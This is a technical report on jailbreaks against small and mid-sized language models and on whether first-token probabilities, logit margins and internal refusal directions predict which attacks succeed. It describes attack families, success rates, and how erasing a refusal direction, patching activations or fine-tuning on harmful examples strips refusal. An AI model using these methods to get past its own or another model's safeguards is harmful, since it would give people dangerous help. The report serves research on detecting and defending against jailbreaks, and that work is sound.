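# Token-level signals that predict jailbreak compliance in small language models

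## What is a token-level signal, and what does a jailbreak test measure?

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. Before each piece, it computes a probability for every piece that could come next. Developers train most chat models to refuse requests for harmful help. A refusal tends to open with familiar words ("Sorry", "I can't"), while an answer often opens with "Sure" or "Here". Jailbreaking means disguising a harmful request so that the model answers it. The model computes the probabilities for the first word before it writes anything, so researchers have asked whether those probabilities predict whether the model will refuse or answer.

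A token-level signal is a measurement of the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens, or of the first few tokens it writes. A token score is a number that researchers compute from this signal to predict whether the model will comply. They usually test how well the score predicts compliance by comparing it with the result of a jailbreak test.

### Tokens, logits and probabilities

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks drawn from a fixed list called the vocabulary. In the notation of *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), a prompt becomes a sequence t₁, …, t_T, and the model assigns each candidate for the next token a probability p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) based on all the tokens before it. The probabilities of all the candidates at one position make up the next-token distribution.

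These distributions are large. The survey *Small Language Models* (2024) lists vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens for the Pythia models, 128,000 for the two smallest text models in Meta's Llama 3.2 series and 251,000 for Bloom. One English word can also occupy several entries, so *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026), which tracks refusal and compliance words through a reply, includes each word both with and without a leading space.

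The model does not produce probabilities directly. It first gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function then converts the logits ℓ into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, "I" with a logit of 2, "Sure" with 1 and "Here" with 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the gaps between logits. When two logits differ by 1, the token with the higher logit is always about 2.7 times as probable as the other. A raw logit for "Sorry" therefore means little without the logits of other tokens for comparison.

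To generate text, a language model starts from some text, chooses a next token from the distribution, appends it and repeats (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024, *Text Generation*). The rule for choosing the token is called the decoding rule. The rules covered in Hugging Face's documentation, *Text generation strategies*, include greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and sampling, which draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

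In the three-token example, greedy decoding always opens with "I", while sampling opens with "Sure" in roughly one run out of four. The chosen token becomes part of the text the model uses to compute the next distribution, so two runs that differ at the first token can produce very different replies. The example also shows that probabilities contain information missing from the reply. Greedy decoding prints "I" whether its probability was 0.67 or 0.99, so the reply doesn't show how close the model was to choosing another token.

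### Where a reply begins

The position of the reply's first token depends on how the chat is formatted. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that the model receives a chat as one continuous sequence of tokens. A chat template turns the separate messages into that sequence and inserts control tokens that mark who is speaking. For many models, the template ends with a generation prompt, a marker that opens the assistant's turn. If the marker is missing, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

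Without the right template, a token score can measure how the model might continue the user's sentence instead of how it might reply. Templates can differ even between closely related models. Hugging Face gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, two chat models that share a base model but use different control tokens.

The format also affects refusals. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares how often attacks succeed with and without the chat template in three model families. The original instruction-tuned models were highly sensitive to removing the role markers or the whole template. A study that does not report its template omits a factor that could change both the token score and the outcome.

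### Refusal training and jailbreaks

A model trained only to continue web text has not been specifically trained to refuse. Developers add that training in a later stage, generally by combining several methods. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* lists the usual ones: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example conversations; reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of reply that people preferred; and direct preference optimisation, which trains on such preferences without a separate reward model.

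All of these methods change the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its logits. They make refusals more probable after some prompts and less probable after others, but they do not add a separate filter that inspects and blocks requests. The resulting safeguards can be fragile. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) cites several studies in which further fine-tuning, in some cases on harmless data, weakened a model's safeguards.

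A jailbreak exploits the same fact from the outside. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, describe it as getting a model past its internal safety restrictions, so that it answers a request that its provider's policies forbid. The text that surrounds and disguises the request is the wrapper. Park and colleagues work with three families of attack:

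- optimised suffixes, strings that a search procedure finds and that follow the request;
- fictional framing, which sets the request inside a story;
- multi-turn context, which relies on earlier turns of the conversation.

There are many other kinds of attack. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) test twelve sets of attack prompts, including persuasive paraphrases, translations and rewrites by a second language model. They point out that the same harmful intent can be worded very differently. A filter that looks for odd strings of text will catch some suffixes but miss a fluent paraphrase, which is much of the reason for examining what the model computes as well as what the user typed.

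### A jailbreak test from start to finish

Park and colleagues, for example, took 60 harmful goals from JailbreakBench, a public collection of test requests, and put each goal through the three families of attack. They attacked the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using greedy decoding. The four models and three attacks made 12 conditions of 60 replies each, or 720 replies in total. The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 acted as the judge and labelled each finished reply as a success or a failure for the attacker.

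The attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. It came to 39.6% over all 720 replies, but that average covers a very wide spread:

| Target model | Optimised suffix | Multi-turn context | Fictional framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8.3% | 5.0% | 55.0% |
| Mistral | 56.7% | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen | 76.7% | 40.0% | 58.3% |
| Gemma | 33.3% | 18.3% | 38.3% |

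Llama and Mistral look equally robust under the multi-turn attack but very different under the suffix attack. The percentages are coarse because each cell has only 60 attempts. One reply changes a percentage by 1.7 points, and 5.0% means three successes.

Other studies set up the test differently. Wang and colleagues used 70 questions spread evenly over 14 categories of risk, switched off random sampling and took their labels from a classifier from HarmBench, another public benchmark. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) reports results from both a language-model judge and a far simpler keyword judge, which looks for 30 refusal phrases. The choice of judge can change the results a good deal.

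Two controls make a test easier to interpret. The first is to send the same goals without a wrapper, as Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) did with 100 harmful goals in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*. The wrappers raised the rate of harmful replies from 5% to 27% on Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 68% to 70% on their Mistral model, so nearly all of the Mistral model's apparent jailbreaks were harmful requests it would have answered anyway. The second control is to put harmless requests into the same wrappers, as Park and colleagues did for another 720 replies. If a token score changes just as much on those requests, it may reflect the wrapper rather than the harm.

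Success in a jailbreak test depends on more than the prompt. In the study by Luo and colleagues, the same 100 wrapped prompts succeeded 27 times against Llama, 70 against Mistral and 10 against Qwen. The researchers therefore treat success as an outcome of a particular combination of target model, decoding rule and judge. A token score that predicts success for one combination may not predict it for another.

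An attack success rate also doesn't measure how the model produced a reply. Park and colleagues note that in a successful attack, the logits of refusal words may have risen briefly, risen too late to matter, or never risen, and all three cases get the same label.

### Which models count as small

Researchers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) uses GPT-2 as an example, which OpenAI released during 2019 in four versions ranging from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Each parameter takes up working memory, so size largely determines whether a model can run on a phone or a laptop.

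Researchers have not agreed on an upper size limit for "small" language models. *A Survey on Collaborative Mechanisms Between Large and Small Language Models* (2025) sets it at a few hundred million parameters. Wang and colleagues give a typical range of about 100 million to 5 billion, but include models of up to 7 billion because so many model families offer that size. *The Rise of Small Language Models in Healthcare* (2025) also goes up to 7 billion, and *Language Models for Materials Discovery and Sustainability* (2025) calls an 8-billion-parameter model small. *What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era* (2024) sets no fixed limit and calls a model small relative to whichever larger model it is compared with.

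*Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) defines small models as those with fewer than 4 billion parameters, which take up less than 8 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. This is the most useful cutoff for this report, which calls models below about 4 billion parameters small and models of 7 to 9 billion mid-sized. All four models that Park and colleagues tested are mid-sized, as is the main target in the study by Luo and colleagues, so their results would count as evidence about small models only under a looser definition.

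### How to grade a prediction

A jailbreak test labels each attempt yes or no and a token score is a number, so the two are usually compared using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

For example, five jailbreak attempts on one model might each get a score that is supposed to be higher when the model is going to comply. Three attempts succeed, with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two fail, with scores of 0.5 and 0.2. Matching every success with every failure gives six pairs. The success has the higher score in five of them, all but the pair of 0.4 and 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half.

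A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives about 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means the score ranks the cases in the wrong order, with failures above successes. Only the order counts, so multiplying all five scores by 100 would not change the result, and one can compare a score in logits with a score in probabilities without converting either.

The choice of positive and negative cases matters as much as the AUROC value. In the example, all the requests are harmful, and those that worked are compared with those that did not. Luo and colleagues call this the outcome AUROC and distinguish it from the harmful-intent AUROC, which compares harmful requests with harmless ones regardless of the model's reply. A high harmful-intent AUROC does not guarantee a high outcome AUROC.

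A filter also needs a cutoff score above which it flags an attempt, and the AUROC doesn't determine one. In the example, a cutoff of 0.55 flags two of the three successes and neither failure, while a cutoff of 0.3 flags all three successes and one of the failures. A filter's true-positive rate is the share of positive cases it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of negative cases it flags. Tehabsim and colleagues, whose negative cases are harmless prompts, set their cutoffs to allow false-positive rates of 5% and 1%. They found that some detectors with a high AUROC still missed much of a given attack family at such a cutoff.

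AUROC can also be unreliable when there are few successes. The multi-turn attack on Llama in the table above produced 3 successes and 57 failures. These form 171 success-failure pairs, but every pair includes one of the same three replies. If the judge had labelled a single reply differently, the AUROC could have shifted noticeably.

The central question is whether a number measured at the start of a reply predicts how the whole reply is judged. The two can differ, because a model can open with "Sure" and then lecture about safety, or apologise and then give the harmful instructions anyway.

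## Why would the first words of a reply reveal refusal?

Refusals from any one chat model tend to open in the same few ways. In *SDialog*, a paper about a toolkit for building and inspecting chat systems, Burdisso, Baroudi and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, then averaged the probabilities of its first output token over each set. "I" averaged 0.95 on the harmful requests, while "Here", the most likely opener on the harmless ones, averaged only 0.26.

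The gap exists because refusals such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and "I cannot assist with that request" share a first token, while harmless requests call for lists, stories and facts, which open in many different ways. That token, "I", could also begin "I'd be happy to help", so it signals refusal here only because this model usually goes on to refuse after writing it. The requests had no jailbreak wrappers, so the figures distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but don't show which jailbreaks succeed.

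Other models begin their refusals just as predictably, but with different words. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two chat models on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma-7B-IT opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that 87 of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 refusals of harmful JailbreakBench requests began "I'm sorry, but I".

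Models use stock refusal phrases less consistently on a wider range of requests. Howard and colleagues ran seven models on 2,650 prompts, about half of which the models should have answered. A detector that looked for known refusal phrases at the start of the reply missed 225 of Qwen2.5-7B's 1,107 refusals, compared with 28 of 1,110 for Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the missed Qwen refusals opened by deflecting or by objecting that the request was illegal or unethical. The opening still nearly always revealed the refusal, since only 31 of the 8,512 refusals across the seven models began by complying.

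### Training that mostly changes the opening

Qi and colleagues argue that the first words of a reply reveal refusal because training a model to refuse changes the next-token distribution mainly at the first few positions and leaves later positions much as they were. They call this shallow safety alignment.

To test this, they compared two chat models with the base models they were trained from, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They used a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to write a harmful answer to each HEx-PHI instruction. They gave each chat model and its base model the same instruction and first few tokens of the harmful answer, then compared the two models' distributions for the next token. Repeating this along the whole answer shows where safety training changed the model's predictions.

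The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the chat model gives token i the probability pᵢ and the base model gives it qᵢ, then

D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The divergence is zero when the distributions match and grows as they become more different. Suppose the vocabulary contained only "I" and "Sure", and the chat model gave them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. If the base model gave 0.05 and 0.95, the divergence would be 2.65 (with natural logarithms). If the base model gave 0.90 and 0.10, it would be about 0.02.

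In both model families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model predicted its continuation much as a model without safety training would.

Qi and colleagues attribute this to what training rewards. People who write example conversations for fine-tuning have little reason to include one in which the assistant starts a harmful answer and then stops. Reinforcement learning scores replies that the model itself produces, and the model can earn the reward just by learning to open with a refusal. Once it has, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it receives hardly any penalty for what it would write after one.

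When Qi and colleagues undid Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety training by training it further on harmful examples, its next-token distributions also changed most at the first few tokens of the reply. Six training steps raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

They also tried to make the training affect later parts of the reply by adding examples that start harmfully and then switch to a refusal. The chat model then differed more from its base model at later positions, and it often resisted common attacks better.

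These 2024 results come from models that are now old, and later work has shown that shallowness depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard direct preference optimisation with a version that presents the training examples in stages. It measures how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe reply, up to position 128, averaged over 200 replies. Staged training produced about three times as much total suppression in all three models tested. Between positions 20 and 100, staged training raised mean suppression from 3.3 to 9.0.

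Staged training also increased suppression at the opening tokens, so deeper training doesn't necessarily erase the signal at the start of a reply. But it could make that signal less useful for prediction, because a model that can recover from a bad start may refuse even after opening with "Sure".

### What the model computes before the first word

A model computes its logits by passing each token through a stack of layers, also called blocks. Each layer updates a long list of numbers called the token's activations, and the logits come from the activations after the last layer. Researchers with access to a model's parameters can read the activations at any layer, or change them and see how this affects the reply.

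In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran each model they studied on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the activations at the template tokens between the user's request and the reply. For each layer and token position, they subtracted the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones, which gave a direction in activation space. They kept the direction that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions and called it the refusal direction.

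Erasing this direction from the models' activations made them refuse far fewer of 100 harmful instructions and produce unsafe replies. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous. The result held across 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, including two with fewer than 4 billion (Qwen 1.8B and Gemma 2B).

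Refusal depends on more than a single direction, though. When Arditi and colleagues permanently erased the direction from Llama-2 7B, attacks succeeded 22.6% of the time with the model's default system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the conversation) and 79.9% without it. For Qwen 7B, the rates were 79.2% with the prompt and 74.8% without it. In at least one model family, then, the system prompt can restore much of the refusal behaviour that the erasure removes.

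Refusal can also be predicted from a model's activations before the reply begins. Howard and colleagues trained a linear classifier on activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model would refuse under greedy decoding. The AUROC was between 0.992 and 0.996 for all seven models. Their benchmarks mix harmful requests with harmless ones, which makes the task easier than telling successful jailbreaks from failed ones, so these values don't measure how well jailbreak success can be predicted.

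The refusal words themselves take shape late in the computation. Howard and colleagues examined Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 blocks, with a method called the logit lens. It takes the activations partway through the model and converts them into logits as if they had come from the last layer. This gives a ranking of possible next tokens at each block. They applied it to 17 refusals and followed the word "sorry" along with the token that begins the actual refusal, such as "cannot":

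| Block | "sorry" ranked first | "cannot" or similar ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| 22 | 14 of 17 | 10 of 17 |
| Final | 17 of 17 | 15 of 17 |

"Sorry" was almost bound to rank first in the last row, because all 17 replies came from greedy decoding and contained the word. The change between blocks 18 and 22 is more informative, but as Howard and colleagues point out, it doesn't locate a decision to refuse. "Sorry" is the third token of "I'm sorry", so the model had already written "I'm" when it computed these rankings.

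The same model carries usable information about the kind of harm in a request many blocks before any refusal word leads the ranking. Howard and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations at the end of the prompt to distinguish ten categories of harm. It reached an average AUROC of 0.903 at the first block and 0.937 at block 22.

The template tokens just before the reply seem to be an unusually good place to read this information. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tested for signs of harm deep inside a reply. Activations at the tokens the model had just written gave a weak signal. When the researchers inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, activations at those tokens separated harmful from harmless content far more clearly, and the separation improved at points further into the reply. This qualifies the shallow-alignment account, because a model's word choices may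 show little trace of safety training in the middle of a harmful answer while its activations still indicate the harm.

### Do token scores follow the refusal direction?

If the opening words reflect the same internal state that Arditi and colleagues manipulated, a score based on words should correlate with the model's activations along the refusal direction. Park and colleagues checked this in the 12 combinations of model and attack described earlier. Their token score was the compliance-refusal margin, the mean logit of a list of compliance words minus that of a list of refusal words. They compared it with how far the activations at the model's middle layer lay along a direction computed from harmful and benign prompts.

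A high margin points to compliance and a high value along the direction points to refusal, so the two should be negatively correlated. Over the first five steps, starting just before the reply, the average correlations were:

| Model | Optimised suffix | Multi-turn context | Fictional framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.78 | −0.70 | −0.79 |
| Mistral | −0.46 | −0.17 | −0.14 |
| Qwen | −0.31 | +0.33 | +0.17 |
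| Gemma | −0.38 | −0.21 | −0.30 |

Ten of the 12 correlations have the expected sign, but their strength varies widely, with one at −0.14 and another at −0.79. The match is strong only for Llama, and two of the three Qwen correlations have the wrong sign. The choice of layer does not fully explain this. When Park and colleagues repeated the test a quarter and three quarters of the way through the layers, Llama again had the strongest match, and one of the three Qwen correlations still had the wrong sign at each depth.

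Park and colleagues attribute the Qwen result to their fixed word lists and report that lists adapted to the model recover more of the signal. They may be right, but the fixed lists already contain "Sorry" and "I'm sorry", which open nearly all of this model's refusals of plain harmful requests. If missing words are the cause, the model must use different words when the request comes in a wrapper.

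Park and colleagues built the direction by contrasting harmful and benign prompts, without using data on which attacks succeeded. They caution that it may partly encode whether the context is harmful, and not only whether the model is about to refuse.

### Does the opening cause the refusal?

Three explanations fit these correlations. An internal state that forms while the model processes the prompt could produce both the opening word and the rest of the refusal, without the word affecting what follows. The word itself could steer the reply, since a text that begins "I cannot" usually goes on to decline. Or the internal state could make a refusal opening likely, and the opening could then help keep the model refusing.

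Choosing between them takes experiments that change something. Some researchers have changed the words and others have changed the activations.

#### Changing the words

Qi and colleagues supplied refusal openings to base models and let the models continue. GPT-4 judged how many of the resulting replies to the HEx-PHI instructions were harmful:

| Supplied opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
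|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Safety training cannot explain these drops, because the models had none. They had learned from ordinary text that people who start to decline a request usually go on to decline it. This is good evidence that the opening can steer what follows. The effect grows with the length of the opening. "I apologize" leaves about one reply in seven harmful, while adding "but I cannot" removes nearly all harmful replies, so one token may steer much less than a phrase. Harmful openings can also steer replies. Forcing a safety-trained model to open with harmful text raised the share of harmful replies from near zero to over 50%.

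Random sampling offers a gentler test, because it changes the opening without anyone choosing the replacement. Howard and colleagues took harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding and drew ten replies to each at several temperatures. Temperature is a setting that flattens the next-token distribution as it rises, so that less probable words appear more often. The replies, 10,190 at each temperature, fell into these groups:

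| Reply | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a known refusal opening | 72.5% | 47.3% |
| Refusal in other words | 23.1% | 45.2% |
| Coherent reply that does not refuse | 4.3% | 6.2% |
| Incoherent or unclassified | 0.1% | 1.2% |

A quarter of the replies lost the standard opening, but nearly all of those were still refusals in different words. If the opening alone caused the refusals, many more of those replies should have been answers. Something other than the usual phrase kept the model refusing, and the obvious candidate is the state it formed while reading the prompt.

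However, the sampled words still affect whether a model refuses. At temperature 2.0, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts that a model refused under greedy decoding led to at least one coherent non-refusal in ten tries, depending on the model. All ten tries started from the same activations at the end of the prompt and differed only in the words sampled after it. The experiment cannot show which word changed the outcome, because temperature affects every token, not just the first.

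The words also seem to feed back into the activations. Howard and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that people can often interpret, to find a feature associated with refusal near the end of Qwen2.5-7B. The feature was active at 56% of the first four positions when a sampled reply repeated the greedy opening, but at only 26% when the reply opened with a different refusal phrase. Park and colleagues found that in Llama, the token margin tended to move one step before the activations moved along the refusal direction. This would be expected if each chosen word shifts the next step's activations, although Park and colleagues describe their study as observational and make no causal claim.

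#### Changing the activations

The refusal-direction experiments by Arditi and colleagues show that an internal change is enough to switch refusal on or off without changing the prompt's wording, but not that jailbreaks work by making that particular change.

Kumar and Ahuja (2026) study one jailbreak at a time in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*. They collected pairs in which a model refused the original harmful request but answered a jailbreak version. Their method, LOCA, runs the model on the jailbreak and replaces small parts of its activations with the corresponding parts from the refused request, a technique called activation patching. A sparse autoencoder supplies the features to replace. After each replacement, LOCA recalculates which change would bring the first-token distribution closest to the one that led to a refusal.

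On Llama-3.1-8B, an average of six to eight such changes in early layers restored the original opening. Gemma-2-2B needed about 12 and Qwen3-8B about 10, both at later layers. Two earlier methods that Kumar and Ahuja adapted for comparison generally failed even after 20 changes. In Llama's early layers, LOCA mostly altered tokens in the user's request. By the middle layers, it had shifted towards the template tokens just before the reply, where Arditi and colleagues extracted their refusal direction.

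In one case, a jailbreak told the model to act in a special mode, and two changes at layer 11 of Llama restored refusal. One strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature that responds to harmless requests for computer code. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the jailbreak had both weakened the signs of harm and made the request resemble ordinary programming. Other cases were harder to interpret. They could not explain why, in an earlier layer, the last change that restored refusal to the same prompt strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions.

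LOCA provides strong evidence that small internal changes can reverse the opening of a successful jailbreak, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the reply, because the main experiment defines a refusal as a reply whose first token matches that of the original refusal. That test can fail when a successful jailbreak also opens with "I", and the refused and successful replies shared a first word in about a tenth of the Llama pairs. Kumar and Ahuja checked whole replies for only 50 Llama samples, after 20 changes each, and LOCA again left fewer successful jailbreaks than the earlier methods.

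Even a perfect result on whole replies would not distinguish the three explanations. Patching changes the internal state, which changes the first word, and the model then continues from that word. The later refusal could come from the altered state, the new word or both. A cleaner experiment would restore the internal state but keep the jailbreak's original opening, then check whether the model still refused.

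The third explanation is the most plausible on current evidence. Supplying the opening words changes the outcome in models without safety training, so words can steer a reply. Most refusals persist when the wording changes, so the usual opening phrase cannot be the only cause. How much each cause contributes probably varies with the model and the depth of its safety training.

#### Recognising harm and refusing it

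Harmfulness and refusal can be separate parts of a model's internal state. Kumar and Ahuja cite *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which reports causal evidence from activations that a model can represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it. They also cite *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which found that the model's activations still marked the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks.

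If a jailbreak suppresses refusal but leaves the recognition of harm intact, the first token should shift towards compliance, while a classifier trained to detect harm in the activations would still flag the request. The token score would then be better for predicting compliance, and the classifier for identifying harmful requests.

Different attacks may also produce the same opening words in different ways. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Field and Casper (2025) used probes (classifiers trained on activations) to guide their interventions, so they too changed activations rather than words. Kumar and Ahuja cite this paper and work by Zhao and colleagues as evidence that different jailbreak strategies bypass refusal through different mechanisms. If so, "Sure" may be a reliable sign of compliance under one kind of wrapper and a poor one under another, even within a single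 model.

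## How are token probabilities turned into a compliance score?

A next-token distribution contains tens or hundreds of thousands of probabilities, which researchers reduce to one score that ranks attempts from likely refusal to likely compliance. They choose which tokens to count, how to combine their probabilities and where in the reply to read them. Some of these choices can make an apparent refusal look like compliance, even when the model is unchanged.

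### Scores from the first token

The simplest score is the probability of one token at the start of the reply. If a model's refusals nearly always begin with "I cannot", a high probability for "I" suggests a refusal.

Arditi and colleagues extended this to a set of tokens. Generating a full reply to every prompt and checking it was slow, so they wanted an estimate from a single pass through the prompt. For each model family, they listed the tokens most likely to begin its refusals, the set R, and added up their probabilities at the position where the reply starts:

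P_refusal = Σ pₜ, summed over the tokens t in R

They then took the log-odds, which they call the refusal metric:

refusal metric = log( P_refusal / (1 − P_refusal) )

The metric is zero when the refusal tokens have half of the probability, and positive when they have more. It also spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1. For example, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 become log-odds of 4.6 and 6.9. A high value indicates refusal, so using the metric to predict compliance requires reversing its sign.

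For Gemma, Yi, Llama 2 and Llama 3, R contains only one token, the "I" that begins "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". Qwen's set also includes "As", from "As an AI". When R has one token, the log-odds rank prompts in the same order as that token's probability, so the two scores have the same AUROC.

An invented example shows how much can depend on "I". Suppose a model gives its first output token these probabilities:

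| First token | Probability (invented) |
|---|---|
| "I" | 0.62 |
| "Sorry" | 0.08 |
| "Here" | 0.15 |
| "Sure" | 0.05 |
| All others | 0.10 |

Counting "I" and "Sorry" as refusal gives a total of 0.70 and log-odds of log(0.70/0.30) = +0.85, which points to refusal. But suppose half of the replies that open with "I" go on to help, perhaps with "I'd be happy to". Then only 0.31 of the 0.62 probability on "I" belongs to refusals, and the total falls to 0.39. The log-odds become log(0.39/0.61) = −0.45, which points to compliance even though the model's probabilities are the same.

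The first-token distribution cannot show which case applies. To find out, a researcher can supply "I" as the first token and read the next distribution. The probability of the longer opening is then a product:

P("I cannot") = P("I") × P("cannot" after "I")

Published lexicons disagree about whether "I" signals refusal or compliance. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) uses eight refusal tokens and eight compliance tokens, and counts "I" as a refusal token. In *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) count it as a compliance token in the smallest lexicon they tested. Either choice could suit a particular model, so the lexicon needs checking against how that model's replies continue after "I".

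### Comparing compliance words with refusal words

The refusal metric treats all tokens outside R alike, so "Sure" counts no more against refusal than a neutral opener such as "The". Adding a compliance lexicon allows a direct comparison between compliance words and refusal words.

The simplest comparison subtracts one logit from another. For two tokens a and b, the softmax function gives pₐ = exp(ℓₐ)/Z and p_b = exp(ℓ_b)/Z, where Z is the same sum over the whole vocabulary. Dividing one by the other cancels Z:

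log(pₐ / p_b) = log( exp(ℓₐ) / exp(ℓ_b) ) = ℓₐ − ℓ_b

The difference between two tokens' logits is therefore the log of the ratio of their probabilities. In the invented example, the logit of "Here" is log(0.15/0.08) = 0.63 higher than that of "Sorry". Someone who has only the two probabilities can calculate this difference.

The compliance-refusal margin applies the same idea to whole lexicons. Park and colleagues define it at step t as

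Sₜ = μ_cmp(t) − μ_ref(t)

where each μ is the mean of the ten highest logits in that lexicon at that step. They took the margin from Li and Liu, who had used it to steer models. In the invented example, with "Here" and "Sure" on one side and "I" and "Sorry" on the other, the margin is −0.94, which favours refusal.

Averaging logits can give a different result from adding probabilities. The mean of several logits corresponds to the geometric mean of the probabilities, so one very improbable word pulls it down sharply. Suppose two refusal words have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.0001, and two compliance words have 0.05 each. The refusal words have eight times as much total probability, yet the margin is +1.72, which favors compliance. Using only the ten highest logits reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

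*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* combines logits with a different function, log-sum-exp, which is log Σ exp(ℓ). Subtracting the refusal log-sum-exp from the compliance log-sum-exp gives the log of the ratio of their total probabilities. In the second invented case, the difference is −2.08, so this method correctly puts the distribution on the refusal side.

A positive margin just before the reply doesn't mean that the model will comply. Nearly all of Park and colleagues' multi-turn attacks on Llama failed, but the average margin at that point was +1.45. The average was positive in all 12 combinations of model and attack, ranging from 0.62 to 11.97, so a margin of 4 on one model can't be compared with a margin of 4 on another.

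To compare models, Park and colleagues convert average margins into a relative position:

RP = (M_success − M_harmful) / (M_benign − M_harmful)

M_success is the average margin for successful attacks, M_harmful is the average for all harmful requests in that combination, and M_benign is the average for harmless requests in the same wrapper. For Llama under fictional framing, the average margin before the reply was 4.43 for harmful requests and 6.50 for harmless ones. The successful attacks had a relative position of 0.35, meaning their average margin was about a third of the way from the harmful average to the harmless one.

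Relative position describes a group of attacks whose outcomes are already known, so it can't predict whether a new one will succeed. It also shrinks towards zero as the attack success rate rises, because the successful attacks make up more of the harmful average. A value near zero can therefore mean that the attack usually works, even if successes and failures have different margins.

### Scores from later in the reply

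A score can also use several positions. Park and colleagues average the margin over the first w steps:

S̄₁:w = (1/w) Σ Sₜ, summed from t = 1 to w

The margin is averaged over windows of three and five steps, and over the whole reply. It is also recorded at the end of the prompt, as S₀. S₁ is the margin for the logits from which the model chooses its first token, so by these definitions it should be nearly identical to S₀. From S₂ onwards, the margin also reflects the tokens the model has already chosen. An average over five steps is therefore not a forecast made before the reply begins.

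Another score records how soon refusal takes the lead:

t_cross = the first step t ≥ 1 at which Sₜ < 0

Park and colleagues tested one harmful question on Mistral with two jailbreak prompts. Refusal first took the lead at step 5 in the multi-turn attack, which failed, and at step 42 in the fictional framing, which succeeded. If refusal never leads, this step (t_cross) has no value, so the researchers give all such replies the same highest rank. Because the margin can dip below zero for a single token, a stricter version requires refusal to lead for two or three steps in a row.

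This score depends heavily on where zero lies. In one check on 60 harmful multi-turn prompts to Llama, adding words to the compliance lexicon raised the average margin over the whole reply from −1.44 to +0.52. Such a shift can delay or remove the first refusal-led step, even though the model's behavior is unchanged. An average margin is less affected, because adding the same amount to every reply's score does not change how the replies rank.

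Entropy needs no lexicon. It measures how widely a model spreads its probability across the vocabulary:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the distribution flattens. It doesn't show whether refusal or compliance is more likely. A distribution with 0.95 on "I" and 0.05 on "Sure" has an entropy of 0.20, and so does one with those values swapped. Researchers therefore need labelled replies to learn whether high entropy goes with compliance in a given model. Park and colleagues use entropy mainly to check that their results don't come from the choice of words alone.

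#### The probability of a chosen phrase

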